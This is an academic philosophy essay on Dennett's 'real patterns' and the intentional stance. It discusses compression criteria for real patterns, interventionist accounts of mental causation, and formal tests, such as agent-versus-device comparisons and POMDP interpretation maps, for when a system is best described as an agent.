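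People who watch the grid soon start to talk about things larger than cells. Five cells in a certain arrangement make a "glider", which reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks and repair itself. Strictly speaking, nothing moves, since cells only turn on and off, but someone who thinks in gliders can predict a good deal without computing any cells. These predictions can fail, because stray debris may break a glider.

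One can in principle build a general-purpose computer out of such parts. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10^13 cells, enough to fill a screen three kilometres wide at one millimetre per cell. The computer could play chess against itself. A viewer who didn't know this would see a hazy glow, but one who did could ignore the cells and predict the next stream of gliders by working out a good move for White.

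Dennett calls the saving "stupendous". He compares finding White's best move in one's head with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand generations. If "a few" means three, that is about 10^18 cell updates. The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10^18 arithmetic operations a second. At ten operations per update, the calculation would take about ten seconds, and less than three hours even if moving data made it a thousand times slower.

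But Dennett's figures are probably far too low. A square of three trillion cells is about 1.7 million cells wide, so a glider needs about seven million generations to cross it. If the machine sends a million signals across, one after another, before choosing a move, the same supercomputer will need more than six years.

Either way, the obstacle is the limited power of computing hardware. If the chess player's strategy were a real pattern only because predicting the moves without it was too much work, it would have become less real as computers improved. Dennett also says that predicting whether a man will duck when someone throws a brick at him "is and will always be intractable" by tracing the photons and neurotransmitters. He may be right about any computer that people will ever build. But Nozick's Martians are stipulated to be able to do that calculation, so Dennett's only remaining argument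 against them is that the description in terms of beliefs and desires is shorter.

### The redundancy objection

However, the Martians' description also seems to do well on length. A complete list of the chess player's history, cell by cell and tick by tick, is about 10^18 bits long. The law of the Life world fits on a line or two, and the first state of the grid takes at most three trillion bits. Together they give the whole history, with no exceptions to list. This description is exact, contains nothing about chess, and is some three hundred thousand times shorter than the full list.

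Suppose we now add to the description that the configuration is playing chess and trying to win. Adding this intentional pattern makes the description longer without making any cell easier to specify, because the law and the first state already determine every cell.

If our world is deterministic, the laws of physics and the complete state of the world at noon determine every turn of Mr Gardner's steering wheel that afternoon. For a Martian who has both, adding that Mr Gardner wants to bring his boss home to dinner only makes the description longer. This would still be true if physics involved chance, because the description would have to list the outcomes of chance events separately, and Mr Gardner's wants don't predict those outcomes. So if a real pattern is one that shortens the description, beliefs and desires seem to be real for us but not for the Martian. Yet Dennett adopted this criterion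 to avoid such dependence on what the observer knows.

He can answer by pointing to his wording, which requires a description to improve on the full list, not to beat every other description. The trains run every ten minutes even if a traveller has the complete timetable and doesn't need to be told so. Similarly, the Martian can do without a pattern because of what he already has, which doesn't show that the pattern isn't there.

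Dennett made a second set of frames that illustrates this reply. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced columns, most densely in the middle of each. He then sharpened the picture by repeatedly choosing three dots in a vertical line and giving all three the colour of the majority. Dark bars with fairly hard edges emerged, although the process included no instruction to print ten black dots and then ten white. A program given the starting number for the random choices could reproduce these frames exactly without any reference to bars. Anyone can still see the bars, and describing the frames in terms of them is shorter than listing every dot.

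The reply succeeds, but it makes the criterion very easy to meet. The story about the lectern's belief and desire gives the same positions as a list of where the lectern was every second for a year, and it is far shorter. The lectern's desire therefore counts as a real pattern too.

### Which patterns one can leave out

Suñé and Martínez offer a stricter test, which improves on one by the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross. They wanted to count as real only the patterns needed to reconstruct the data in full. In the simplified version that Suñé and Martínez discuss, a pattern is real only if it carries some information about the data and no shorter pattern is enough to reconstruct all the data.

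Suñé and Martínez show that this test accepts patterns that are partly noise. They imagine three random strings of 200 megabytes each, joined into one string A, and data that consist of A written twice. A is clearly a real pattern in the data, and so is its first third, since that also occurs twice. If 200 megabytes of unrelated noise are added to the first third, the result still carries information about the data. Nothing shorter than A can reconstruct the data, so the result passes the test even though half of it is noise.

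They therefore compare patterns with one another. Let K(D|P) be the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when it has P as an input. A pattern Q is dispensable for D if there is another pattern P such that:

- K(D|P,Q) = K(D|P), which means that someone who has P gains nothing from having Q as well; and
- K(P) < K(Q), which means that P is simpler than Q.

A pattern is real if it carries information about some data and is not dispensable for them. (The data must come from actual research, since otherwise one could make any random string real by writing it twice.)

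This rules out the lectern as a believer. "It stays put" predicts every position that the story about belief and desire predicts, and it is simpler, so the story is dispensable. A thermostat's desire for warmth can likewise be replaced by "the heating comes on below 19 degrees". Neither result depends on who is predicting, so this is the kind of difference between people and lecterns that Dennett was looking for. But it also rules out the thermostat, which he wanted to count as a very modest believer.

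The chess player's strategy, by contrast, counts as real. The first condition holds, because the law and the first state of the grid make the strategy superfluous for anyone who has them. But the second condition fails, because the first state contains the entire machine, including a chess program and all the gliders and eaters that run it, and is much more complex than a description of how the machine plays. By the same reasoning, the complete state of the world at noon cannot make Mr Gardner's wish to bring his boss home dispensable, because it is vastly more complex than the wish. A simpler pattern could still do so, if one exists.

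Keeping a pattern because the physical description is too long may look like a trick. Suñé and Martínez introduce the second condition to break ties, where each of two patterns makes the other superfluous. There is no tie here, since the chess moves can be derived from the physics but not the reverse. Someone could limit the condition to ties, in which case neither the strategy nor the gliders would count as real patterns.

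Their own example is a good reason not to do that. Anyone who has the whole of A gains nothing from also having its first third, so under the limited condition the first third would not be real. Yet researchers who had discovered only that this third occurs twice would have learnt something true and useful about the data, and it would still be true after a colleague discovered the rest. The chess player's strategy relates to the physics roughly as the first third relates to A.

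The redundancy objection would also imply that water is not real. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, considers a sealed box of fluid, which can be described either as about 10^24 atoms or as a continuous substance with a density, pressure and temperature at each point. Physicists can derive the equations of fluid flow from the motions of the atoms, and in many cases they have calculated quantities such as viscosity this way and matched measurements. A predictor who had the atomic description would therefore gain nothing from the fluid description. Physicists still treat fluids as real, and Wallace defends this with a criterion he takes from Dennett, on which a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well.

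Wallace answers the view that only atoms are real by pointing out that atoms are themselves patterns in something deeper, and that nobody has yet found the bottom level. The comparison with fluids shows only that deriving a pattern from physics doesn't abolish it. Nobody has derived belief-desire psychology from neurons, so the case for beliefs still rests on how well they predict and explain behaviour.

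A more worrying possibility is that the universe began in a very simple state. The laws and that initial state might then be simpler than a description of what one man wants, and both of Suñé and Martínez's conditions would seem to count against nearly everything, including planets. But the laws and initial state generate an entire universe, while the data concern one husband on one road. To pick him out, one would have to add a description of where he is in it, and nobody knows whether that would be shorter than a description of what he wants.

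McAllister rejects the project of using compression to separate real patterns from bogus ones. He notes that one can write any data as the sum of any pattern and a remainder. Suppose a cause in the world produces a pattern in the data, and the data also happen to fit a bogus pattern that nothing caused. By rearranging the other causes at work, an experimenter could change the noise until the bogus pattern compressed the data better than the genuine one, even though the genuine cause was still operating. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are. Dennett had planned to reply to each contributor to the book that includes McAllister's chapter, but he died before he could, as Millhouse, one of the book's editors, explains in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026).

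This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a pattern as evidence of a separate structure behind the data. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought of beliefs this way and expected to find the same pattern in the brain, in a cleaner form. Dennett thought instead that many small processes could together produce the order without any underlying structure that resembles a belief, as in his second set of frames. He can also accept that enough noise will destroy a pattern even while its cause is still operating, as happened in frame F. Even if every pattern is real in McAllister's sense, most of them do not shorten the description of the data.

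### Moves, keys and computing time

Our data about people are coarse and partial, such as a record of who went where and what they said, and for such data the comparison with physics comes out differently than it would for a complete list of particles. If we record only the chess player's moves, and each position has thirty legal moves, naming the one played takes about five bits. Dennett remarks that the intentional stance can usually rule out only ninety percent of the legal moves. If the actual move is always among the three that remain, the stance saves about 3.3 bits per move, or about 265 bits in a game of eighty moves.

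The length of a description of good chess has to be subtracted from this saving. A tiny chess program of a thousand bytes is eight thousand bits long, so it would save more bits than it uses after about thirty games. A plain list of the moves in those games takes around twelve thousand bits. The first state of the grid takes three trillion bits, which is hundreds of millions of times longer than the list it is supposed to shorten. Even a compact blueprint of the machine would have to include a chess program along with everything else in the machine. So only the intentional pattern, not the physical description, compresses this record.

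The calculation also shows that Dennett conflates describing the chess moves with compressing the behaviour of the cells. The chess description lets us recover the moves but not the trillions of cells, so it is hardly a compressed version of what the cells do. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), Millhouse attacks the same assumption, that a high-level model is a compressed representation of a system's fine-grained behaviour. He argues that the way data scientists work undermines this traditional justification for real patterns, and that defenders of real patterns need a revised research programme.

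The thirty games will not much impress the Martian, because he already has the first state of the grid and doesn't count it towards the length of his description. But to report the moves, he also needs a key that matches streams of gliders to moves, and the physics doesn't supply one. With a long enough key, somebody could read a brilliant game of chess into a passing cloud by pairing each successive shape of the cloud with whatever move comes next, but the game would be in the key rather than the cloud.

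Millhouse's other paper, *Really Real Patterns* (2021), deals with this problem. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. The institute's example is a brain scan of a dead salmon, in which researchers found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective in social situations. They ran the scan to warn colleagues against reading too much into such scans. According to a passage quoted by Geometry Matters, a key is simpler when the physical states that count as the same are similar to one another and different from the rest. The chess machine's key can be simple in this way because the machine can use the same stream of gliders for "rook takes queen" every time.

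A short key may be harder to find for people than for a chess-playing pattern in the Game of Life. Bennett's unity condition favours intentional concepts precisely when the episodes they unite have little physically in common, as with Mr Gardner's various ways of getting the wine home. A key that went directly from particles to "getting home with some wine" would be extremely long. One might instead go in stages, from particles to bottles and cars and then to actions, just as one goes from cells to gliders to chess moves. Nobody has written such a key for a person, so it is unknown whether the stages would add up to a short one.

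Suppose the Martian does get a key. He can then report every move in advance without needing the idea that the machine is trying to win. So the point about coarse data shows only that he must recognise moves. The machine's motives are a further regularity among the moves, which he could discover by trying to compress the record.

A count of bits also leaves out computing time. Ladyman and Ross's original definition relied on "logical depth", the number of steps needed to get from the shortest program to the data, and Suñé and Martínez say it could be added back to theirs. The law and the first state make a short description, but computing a single move from them takes around 10^18 cell updates, even by Dennett's low estimate. A small chess program could find a likely move with a tiny fraction of that computation. Ladyman says in *Patterns All The Way Up* that a fine-grained description is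 possible in principle but takes much more computation.

The number of steps is as objective as the number of bits, so the Martian would have to agree that the intentional route is shorter, even though he has no reason to take it. A neural-level predictor would benefit from the shorter route because it runs on real hardware, where every step takes time and energy.

Ladyman also warns against relying too heavily on the Game of Life. It has one privileged bottom level and only one kind of data, so the chess player's strategy shows only in the cells. Scientists accept an object as real when independent kinds of evidence point to it, as they did with atoms. This standard helps the case for treating people's plans as real. Mr Gardner's plan for the evening shows in what he says on the telephone, what he buys, and his annoyance when he finds the shop shut.

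Dennett ends by using the criterion against Churchland, who expects neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that everyone will abandon belief and desire for it. Dennett concedes that a description at the level of neurons will predict some of what belief-desire psychology treats as noise. But a model that follows billions of neurons is close to a full list, and far more complex than the few sentences we use to explain why a man stopped for wine. By Suñé and Martínez's test, such a model could predict perfectly without making those sentences dispensable. Churchland would need a description, perhaps in a handful of brain variables, that is simpler than talk of beliefs and desires and preserves all the information about behaviour that we get from such talk. Dennett admits that this is possible, but offers to bet against it.

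## What can be changed without changing the outcome

Dennett's bet against Churchland is about how briefly one can describe what people do. Another of his arguments against the Martians starts from what it takes to explain what people do.

The Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. They predict the exact motions of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords as he speaks. But he could have moved and spoken in indefinitely many other ways, or someone else could have made the call, with almost the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that Martians who do not see this have missed a real pattern, even though all their predictions are right.

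A forecast covers only what will happen, not what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the broker has a cold. The vibrations the Martian calculates include both the hoarseness and the words "five hundred", and nothing in the calculation marks the hoarseness as irrelevant. We know that the broker would have bought just as many shares in a clear voice, and fewer if the word had been "fifty", and knowing this is part of knowing why 500 shares changed hands.

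Dennett compares the order for 500 shares to a spark plug. To understand an engine, you have to realise that various devices would work in the same socket, and he thinks there are also "societal sockets", which any way of ordering the shares will fit. But a Martian could just as easily miss this fact about spark plugs, which have no desires, so the comparison doesn't by itself bring in belief and desire. To do that, Dennett adds "pivot points", where what people do depends on whether they believe or desire a particular thing and on nothing else about them. For example, if the broker believes that his client asked for the shares, he will order them regardless of what he had for lunch.

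### Two black boxes

Dennett's *Two Black Boxes* (1992) tells a story about scientists who are nearly in the Martians' position. He included the story in his book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995).

A copper wire connects two boxes. Box A has two buttons, *a* and *b*, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing *a* always makes the red light flash, and pressing *b* always makes the green one flash. Scientists run a few billion trials without seeing the amber light flash. Cutting the wire stops the effect, so they expect to discover one kind of signal for red and another for green.

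When they tap the wire, they find that each press sends 10,000 bits, in a different pattern every time. They open box B, which contains an ordinary supercomputer with a huge program and database, and trace what happens to each string of bits. They can explain every step, and the same string always produces the same light. They then alter some of A's strings on the way to B, and the amber light nearly always comes on. It also comes on for almost every string they make up at random. There are about 10^3010 possible strings of this length, and all but a tiny fraction turn on the amber light.

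Box A contains another supercomputer, of a different make and running a different program. It consults a fast internal clock before composing each string, so the strings never repeat. By now the scientists can trace every signal from button to light, but they can't say what the red strings have in common. To find out which light a new string will produce, they have to run it through B or work through B's program by hand.

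Then the builders, Al and Bo, turn up and explain the boxes. Al had spent years filling box A with true statements about everything from baseball to biology, along with a program for deducing more. Bo had done the same for box B in a different computer language. Pressing *a* makes A pick a statement that it stores or can deduce, translate it into English and send it in a standard code. B translates the sentence and checks it against its own database, flashing red for true and green for false. Pressing *b* makes A send a false statement. B flashes amber for anything that isn't a well-formed English sentence. After this explanation, anyone can compose a string that triggers the red light by encoding "Whales don't fly", or one that triggers the green light by encoding "New York is the capital of Spain".

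Dennett concludes that nobody could explain why *a* lights red without terms such as "true" or "believes". He accepts that some property of the bit patterns must also distinguish the red strings, but he calls it "utterly inscrutable" and says it can't replace a compact explanation. He thinks the same is true of the sounds that English speakers hear as "r", which have no simple acoustic property in common.

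An engineer could explain the regularity without mentioning truth or belief, by saying that A sends sentences it can derive from its stored sentences, that B flashes red for sentences it can derive from its own, and that the two stores largely overlap. Derivation only rearranges symbols by rules. But this leaves the overlap unexplained. Al and Bo worked separately for years, and their databases agree because both men were recording facts about the same world. If we ignore that the sentences are mostly true, the agreement looks like an enormous coincidence.

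### Causes as things one could change

Dennett wrote the story partly to answer critics who thought *Real Patterns* implied that beliefs are only patterns in behaviour and cause none of it. In a footnote to that essay, he says that anyone who finds such a pattern has thereby found a causal power, "a difference in the world that makes a subsequent difference testable". In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen complains that Dennett never connects this remark to any theory of causation, and proposes one.

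According to interventionism, which the philosopher James Woodward developed, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, while other relevant things stay fixed. The intervention must not affect Y except through X. To test whether penicillin cures an infection, for example, researchers give it to some patients and a placebo to others. If the patients on penicillin also got better nursing, their recovery would not show that the drug worked.

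This test helps show what causes what in the story of the boxes. The light depends on what B has stored, not on whether the sentence is true now. If whales began to fly tomorrow, "Whales don't fly" would still turn the light red, whereas changing the entry about whales in B's database could turn it green. But if whales had flown all along, both Al and Bo would have recorded that instead, and *a* would still have turned the light red, because the regularity depends on the two databases matching, whatever they contain.

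Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* gives the example of a contestant who wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. Listing the particular beliefs that the questions happened to test would explain his win less well, because he would have won with other questions too. He would even have won if the facts about snacks had been different, as long as his beliefs had matched them.

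Eronen applies the interventionist test to beliefs. Jim says he is going to get coffee, and Jane predicts he will go to the kitchen. If Jim believed the kitchen had run out, he would probably go to the cafeteria instead. Changing his belief would change where he goes, so his belief is a cause of where he goes.

Psychologists have done something similar in experiments on misinformation. In Eronen's example, people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and later read that the hat was red. When asked about the hat, they say it was red. Eronen takes this as an intervention on a belief. But the experimenters directly changed only what people read and observed what they said, so an eliminativist could insist that only brain states linked the reading to the answer. People might also repeat what they read without believing it.

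Eronen judges whether beliefs are real by the same standard as Ladyman, which is that independent kinds of evidence should point to the same thing. If a false remark and a doctored photograph both led people to say that a man's hat was red, and to pick a man in a red hat out of a line-up, a changed belief would explain all these results well. The standard also gives a convincing reason for doubting that a thermostat has beliefs, since its "belief" about the temperature shows in hardly anything except whether the heating is on. This reason is better than Eronen's suggestion that we have no clear idea of how to intervene on the thermostat's "belief", because holding a match to the sensor would seem to do it.

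### Whether neurons leave beliefs anything to do

Dennett first told the story of the boxes in response to a talk by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who is known for arguing that physical causes leave no work for mental ones. If Kim is right, an explanation in terms of beliefs cites something that makes no difference, and the Martian is right to omit it. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, presents the problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

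- Mental properties are distinct from physical properties, though physical properties necessitate them.
- Every event has a complete causal explanation in physical terms.
- Some events have causal explanations in mental terms.
- An event that has a complete causal explanation in terms of one set of properties has none in terms of any other.

Yablo illustrates the last claim with a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel who points at the town before dawn and thinks he is making the courthouse clock strike. The cogwheels had already guaranteed that it would strike, so his pointing was irrelevant. But physical events in the boy's brain had also guaranteed that his finger would move, so by the same reasoning his decision to point was irrelevant to the movement.

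The interventionist test requires other things to stay fixed, but Woodward (2022) argues in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* that when we intervene on a higher-level variable, we should not require its physical basis to stay fixed too. If we did, the test would seem to support Kim, because nobody can change a belief while keeping the whole brain fixed. Scientists do not require this elsewhere. To test whether a newspaper's editorial policy affects votes, nobody tries to change the policy while keeping every particle in the newsroom where it was.

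The philosopher Michael Baumgartner objects that this makes mental causation true by stipulation. If changing the brain counts as changing the belief, the belief automatically counts as a cause of whatever the brain causes. Eronen answers that many combinations of brain states can underlie one belief, and that it is an empirical question whether behaviour depends more stably on the belief than on any single physical variable. But he admits that once we knew the full causal structure, no further experiment could confirm or refute mental causation. The Martian knows that structure, so he could side with Kim and still get every prediction right. He would then also have to deny that editorial policies affect votes. Weslake thinks that interventionism makes Kim's principle false, but that the way it does so exposes a weakness in interventionism.

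### How much detail a cause should have

Even if both the belief and the brain state are causes, one of them may explain an action better. Yablo's best-known example is Sophie, a pigeon who has learnt to peck at red targets and no others. *Proportionality* (2021) recounts that she sees a scarlet target and pecks. Citing scarlet as the cause is too specific, because she would have pecked at crimson too, and citing a bright colour is too general, because she ignores bright green. Yablo calls red proportional to the effect.

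He defines proportionality using "screening off". One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. Red screens off scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. A proportional cause screens off its more specific versions, and no more general version screens it off. In the broker's case, the order for 500 shares is like red, the exact vibrations of his voice are like scarlet, and "he made a telephone call" is like "a bright colour".

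Yablo uses proportionality against Kim's exclusion argument, since a man in pain would still have winced if slightly different neurons had been involved. This does not refute Kim. The survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* points out that the neural state was sufficient for the wince even if it was too specific to be the best candidate for its cause, and the exclusion argument can start from sufficiency. McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, concludes that defenders of mental causation need a different argument. Proportionality also seems too strict as a requirement on causes, since hemlock killed Socrates even though another poison would have killed him too.

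Proportionality is more plausible as a guide to good explanation. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* gives a simple reason to prefer proportional causes: they are more informative. If we know that Sophie's pecking depends on whether the target is red, we can infer that she will treat scarlet differently from cyan. But if we know only that she treats scarlet differently from cyan, we can't infer what she will do with crimson.

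### Rerunning the world

The Martian may reply that he can find this out by calculation. He can raise the broker's voice by a semitone in his model and see whether the market closes differently, just as he could rerun the Gardners' evening with heavier traffic. He can repeat the test with a broker who has a cold, or with a different broker. Eventually he will have a table of what can be changed without changing the outcome, which seems to be what Dennett said he had missed.

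To fill in the table, the Martian has to decide which changes to try. The scientists in Dennett's story tried billions of altered strings, and almost all of them turned out amber. Changing the broker's atoms at random would likewise rarely produce an order, because hardly any arrangement of the atoms in a throat produces speech. Anyone who knows what an order is can easily think of other ways to place one, such as sending a fax. The Martian has to search through all the possible changes. He has the power to do that, but a neural-level predictor would need some guide to which ones are worth trying.

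The Martian must then decide which of the alternatives belong together. A method from machine learning called causal feature learning provides a rule. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues developed it to work out, for example, which feature of a camera image makes a self-driving car stop, starting from nothing but pixels. Let Y be the effect of interest, and let P(Y = y | do(x)) be the probability that Y takes the value y if someone intervenes to bring about the detailed state x. Two detailed states x₁ and x₂ belong in the same group if and only if

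P(Y = y | do(x₁)) = P(Y = y | do(x₂)) for every value y.

If x is the exact hue of a target and Y is whether Sophie pecks, the rule sorts the hues into two groups, red and not red, without anyone having to supply the concept of red in advance.

But somebody has to choose Y. Suppose the Martian chooses the complete physical state of the world when the market closes. In classical mechanics, two different states of an isolated system never develop into the same later state, so a hoarse broker and a clear-voiced one always lead to different final states, even if the only difference is in how the air moves. Each way of speaking would be in a group of its own, and nothing could be changed without changing the outcome, so the pattern appears only if Y leaves out most of what happens.

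Nozick's Martians already predict the ink marks that record the closing Dow Jones average, so the Martian might choose the shape of those marks as the outcome to hold fixed. He can do this without knowing what a share is, but he would group the wrong events together. An order for 500 shares may well leave the average unchanged, and he would then group placing the order with not placing it. If the order does move the average, a rumour or a clerk's typing error might have moved it by the same amount, and he would have to group these with the order.

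Philosophers have the same trouble with Sophie, who would also peck if someone tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. It would be odd to say that she pecked because of "a red target or a tickle or a shock". One remedy the survey discusses is to require the members of a group to be physically similar, but the different ways of ordering shares are not physically similar. The philosopher Brian Weatherson suggests that the members need only belong together by the standards of the relevant science, which for shares is economics, a science the Martian does not have.

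To pick out orders for 500 shares, the predictor would have to sort by several outcomes at once, such as the entry in the share register and the money that leaves the client's account. He can describe each of these as an arrangement of ink or magnetised metal, but the laws of physics do not single them out from countless other such arrangements. We care about these ones because they settle who owns what. Sorting by the effect on the market therefore does use the human-scale description to choose the outcomes, even if everything after that choice is physics.

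The Martian might make the same choice without our help. He could try vast numbers of possible outcomes and keep those that gave simple, stable groups, in effect searching for patterns by compression. If he succeeded, he would have a concept that played the same role as "order for 500 shares", whatever he called it. Rerunning the world would then have led him to the human-scale description, and would not have shown that he could explain the market without it.

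The Martian could also refuse to group anything and say that the full table is already the best explanation. Woodward's recent work gives him some support. According to the survey, Woodward now thinks that proportionality allows coarse descriptions but does not require them, and he accepts that complete physical explanations would satisfy it best. He adds that nobody ever has one, but the Martian does. For any exact physical state, the Martian can look up what would have followed. But he can't tell us what would have happened had the broker ordered fifty shares until he knows which rows of the table are orders for fifty. So belief-desire psychology and the rest of our human-scale vocabulary are dispensable for explaining why one exact physical state followed another, but we need them, or something equivalent, to answer the questions that people actually ask.

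So far the Martian has identified only orders. To identify beliefs and desires, he would have to go back a step and sort the broker's brain states by whether the broker places the order. Yablo quotes Quine's remark that no "manageable anatomical description" could cover all the states that would count as a cat's wanting to get onto a roof. But the Martian could keep a very long list of the states, as with Bennett's food-seeking animal.

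But the Martian will not get beliefs and desires by sorting people by a single action. One broker buys the shares because he thinks they will rise and wants his client to make money. Another buys them because he thinks they will fall and wants his client to lose money. Both place the same order, so the Martian puts them in the same group. To tell them apart, he has to rerun the day with different news. If each hears beforehand that General Motors is in trouble, the broker who wants his client to make money will cancel, and the other will go ahead.

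## Formal tests for when a system is best described as an agent

Once the Martian can tell the two brokers apart by how each would react to bad news, he is close to saying that one wants his client to make money and the other doesn't, though he could also go on talking about brain states. Dennett gave no exact rule for choosing between the stances, but several researchers have since proposed rules. These differ on how learning more about the mechanism should affect an observer's choice, and Nozick's objection depends on that question.

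### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of description to decide whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. A device description gives the output for each input. An agent description gives a goal, from which we work out which outputs would best achieve it. A falling stone is better described as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves for the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but a device description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

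To compare the two, an observer records the system's inputs *x* and its outputs *y*. Each device description gives the outputs some probability. The observer averages these probabilities, giving more weight to the descriptions that seemed likelier at the start, and gets D(y | x). Doing the same for the agent descriptions gives A(y | x). If the observer began undecided, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | x, y) = A(y | x) / [A(y | x) + D(y | x)].

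Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that an experimenter steered around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 3 × 10^14 possible rules. Their agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon, and may sometimes choose a bad move. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of description assigned to the path. A lower number means a better fit, and a gap of one multiplies the odds in favour of the better description by about 2.7.

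| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
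| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

So the triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon counts as an agent at odds of nearly a thousand to one. The odds are even higher for the clumsy triangle, because the blue balloon is so hard to reach that a simple device would hardly ever get there by accident.

These verdicts depend heavily on which descriptions the observer included. The triangle that changed course is classified as an agent only if agents may change their goals. Otherwise the agent score rises to 92.1 and the device description wins. The triangle that turned at walls might seem to want to avoid them, but the test did not score that goal because it was not among the four included. The formula also cannot return "neither", so it gives the random triangle a 92% probability of being a device, even though guessing blindly among four moves would have scored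 138.6, better than either description.

### An observer who knows the program

Suppose someone opens up the triangle that went to the magenta balloon and finds a program listing its moves. They can now describe the triangle as a device that was certain to take that path, and a probability of one is a score of zero. The agent description still scores 11.3, so the odds that the triangle is a device, given the same path, are now about 80,000 to one. A Laplacean predictor would have a device description this accurate for everything, including people.

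An observer who sees only behaviour is better protected from this reversal, but only up to a limit. Orseau and colleagues suggest considering every computable device and halving its weight for each extra bit in its description. Some of these devices contain an "interpreter", a general program that takes a goal and works out how to pursue it. A device description can therefore imitate any agent description by including the interpreter, which adds a fixed number of bits. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, the agent description can never get more than 10,000 bits ahead, however long the observer watches. That is an enormous lead in practice (odds of 2^10,000 to one), but it comes from a decision to count the planning program in the length of the device description and not in that of the agent description. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising devices for computing time, note that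 everything might then look like an agent, and propose a handicap for agents to compensate.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares the agent description with random choice instead of with mechanisms. In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Someone who guesses blindly which way it will go gets an average score of 0.69 on the scale used above. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese but makes mistakes scores 0.50. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a goal-directedness of 0.69. Nothing we discover about the mouse's neurons can change these figures, because the calculation doesn't use forecasts from neurons.

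This measure correctly gives the lectern a score of zero, because a lectern can do only one thing and there is nothing to predict. But a thermostat that always switches correctly gets the highest possible score, which a human being rarely would. The score also depends on which goals we consider, since any system that behaves predictably gets the highest score for aiming at its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that knowing a system's internal algorithm could show which variables it is really aiming at. On that view, learning about the mechanism would help us find the right agent description, whereas in the contest with devices it helped us discard the agent description.

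### Reading beliefs from physical states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, drop the comparison of predictions altogether. They assume that we already know everything about how the system works, and ask whether we can consistently read its physical states as beliefs and its outputs as sensible actions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard kind of problem in which one must act to gain rewards without seeing the full state of the world.)

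The system is a machine with internal states *m*, which change when it receives an input *i*. An *interpretation map* ψ assigns to each internal state a probability distribution ψ(m) over the hidden states *h* of an imagined world. The interpretation also includes a model κ(h′, i | h, a), which gives the probability that the world will move to state h′ and produce input *i* if it is in state *h* and the machine takes action *a*. The interpretation must meet two conditions.

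1. If input *i* takes the machine from *m* to m′, then ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule makes of ψ(m) after that input. The probability that ψ(m′) gives to h′ must be Σ_h κ(h′, i | h, a) ψ(h | m), divided by the sum of the same expression over all possible h′.
2. The machine's output in state *m* must be the best action for someone with the beliefs ψ(m) and the goal in question.

One worked example, based on a decision problem that the engineer Edward Sondik published in 1978, is a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives the input "2", the number drops to 0.12. A second "2" lowers it to about 0.105, which is below the threshold of 0.1188, so the output changes. An engineer could describe all this as arithmetic, but we can also read the number as the probability that the hidden world is in its first state. On that reading,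 0.12 and 0.105 are exactly the values that Bayes' rule gives, and the output changes exactly when it should under Sondik's solution.

A Martian is ideally placed to run this test, because it requires full knowledge of the physics. No further physical fact can overturn a reading that passes. This is close to what Dennett needed against Nozick, because whether the reading exists depends on how the machine works, not on what anybody finds useful. The test depends only on the machine's internal workings, so the machine can reason correctly from a false picture of the world, as the husband does when he drives to a shop that has closed.

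### Too many readings, and too few

A machine that fits one interpretation usually fits many, which is a problem for these tests. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which introduced the interpretation map, describes a machine that takes in coin tosses and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. We can interpret it as working out which of two equally likely coins is in use. If one coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the other one-third, each head doubles the odds on the first coin, so a count of three means odds of eight to one. If the coins instead land heads three-quarters and one-quarter of the time, each head triples the odds, and the same count means 27 to one. Both interpretations are consistent, and nothing inside the machine favours either.

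*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) pairs an imagined environment with a definition of success, and counts a system as an agent for that pair if no other system would have a better chance of succeeding at least once. The paper proves that every system is an agent for some such pair. It also proves that if a system's behaviour involves no chance, there is always a pair for which no other behaviour does as well. We can construct this pair by attributing to the system, even if it is a falling stone, the belief that it will fail forever unless it does exactly what it does.

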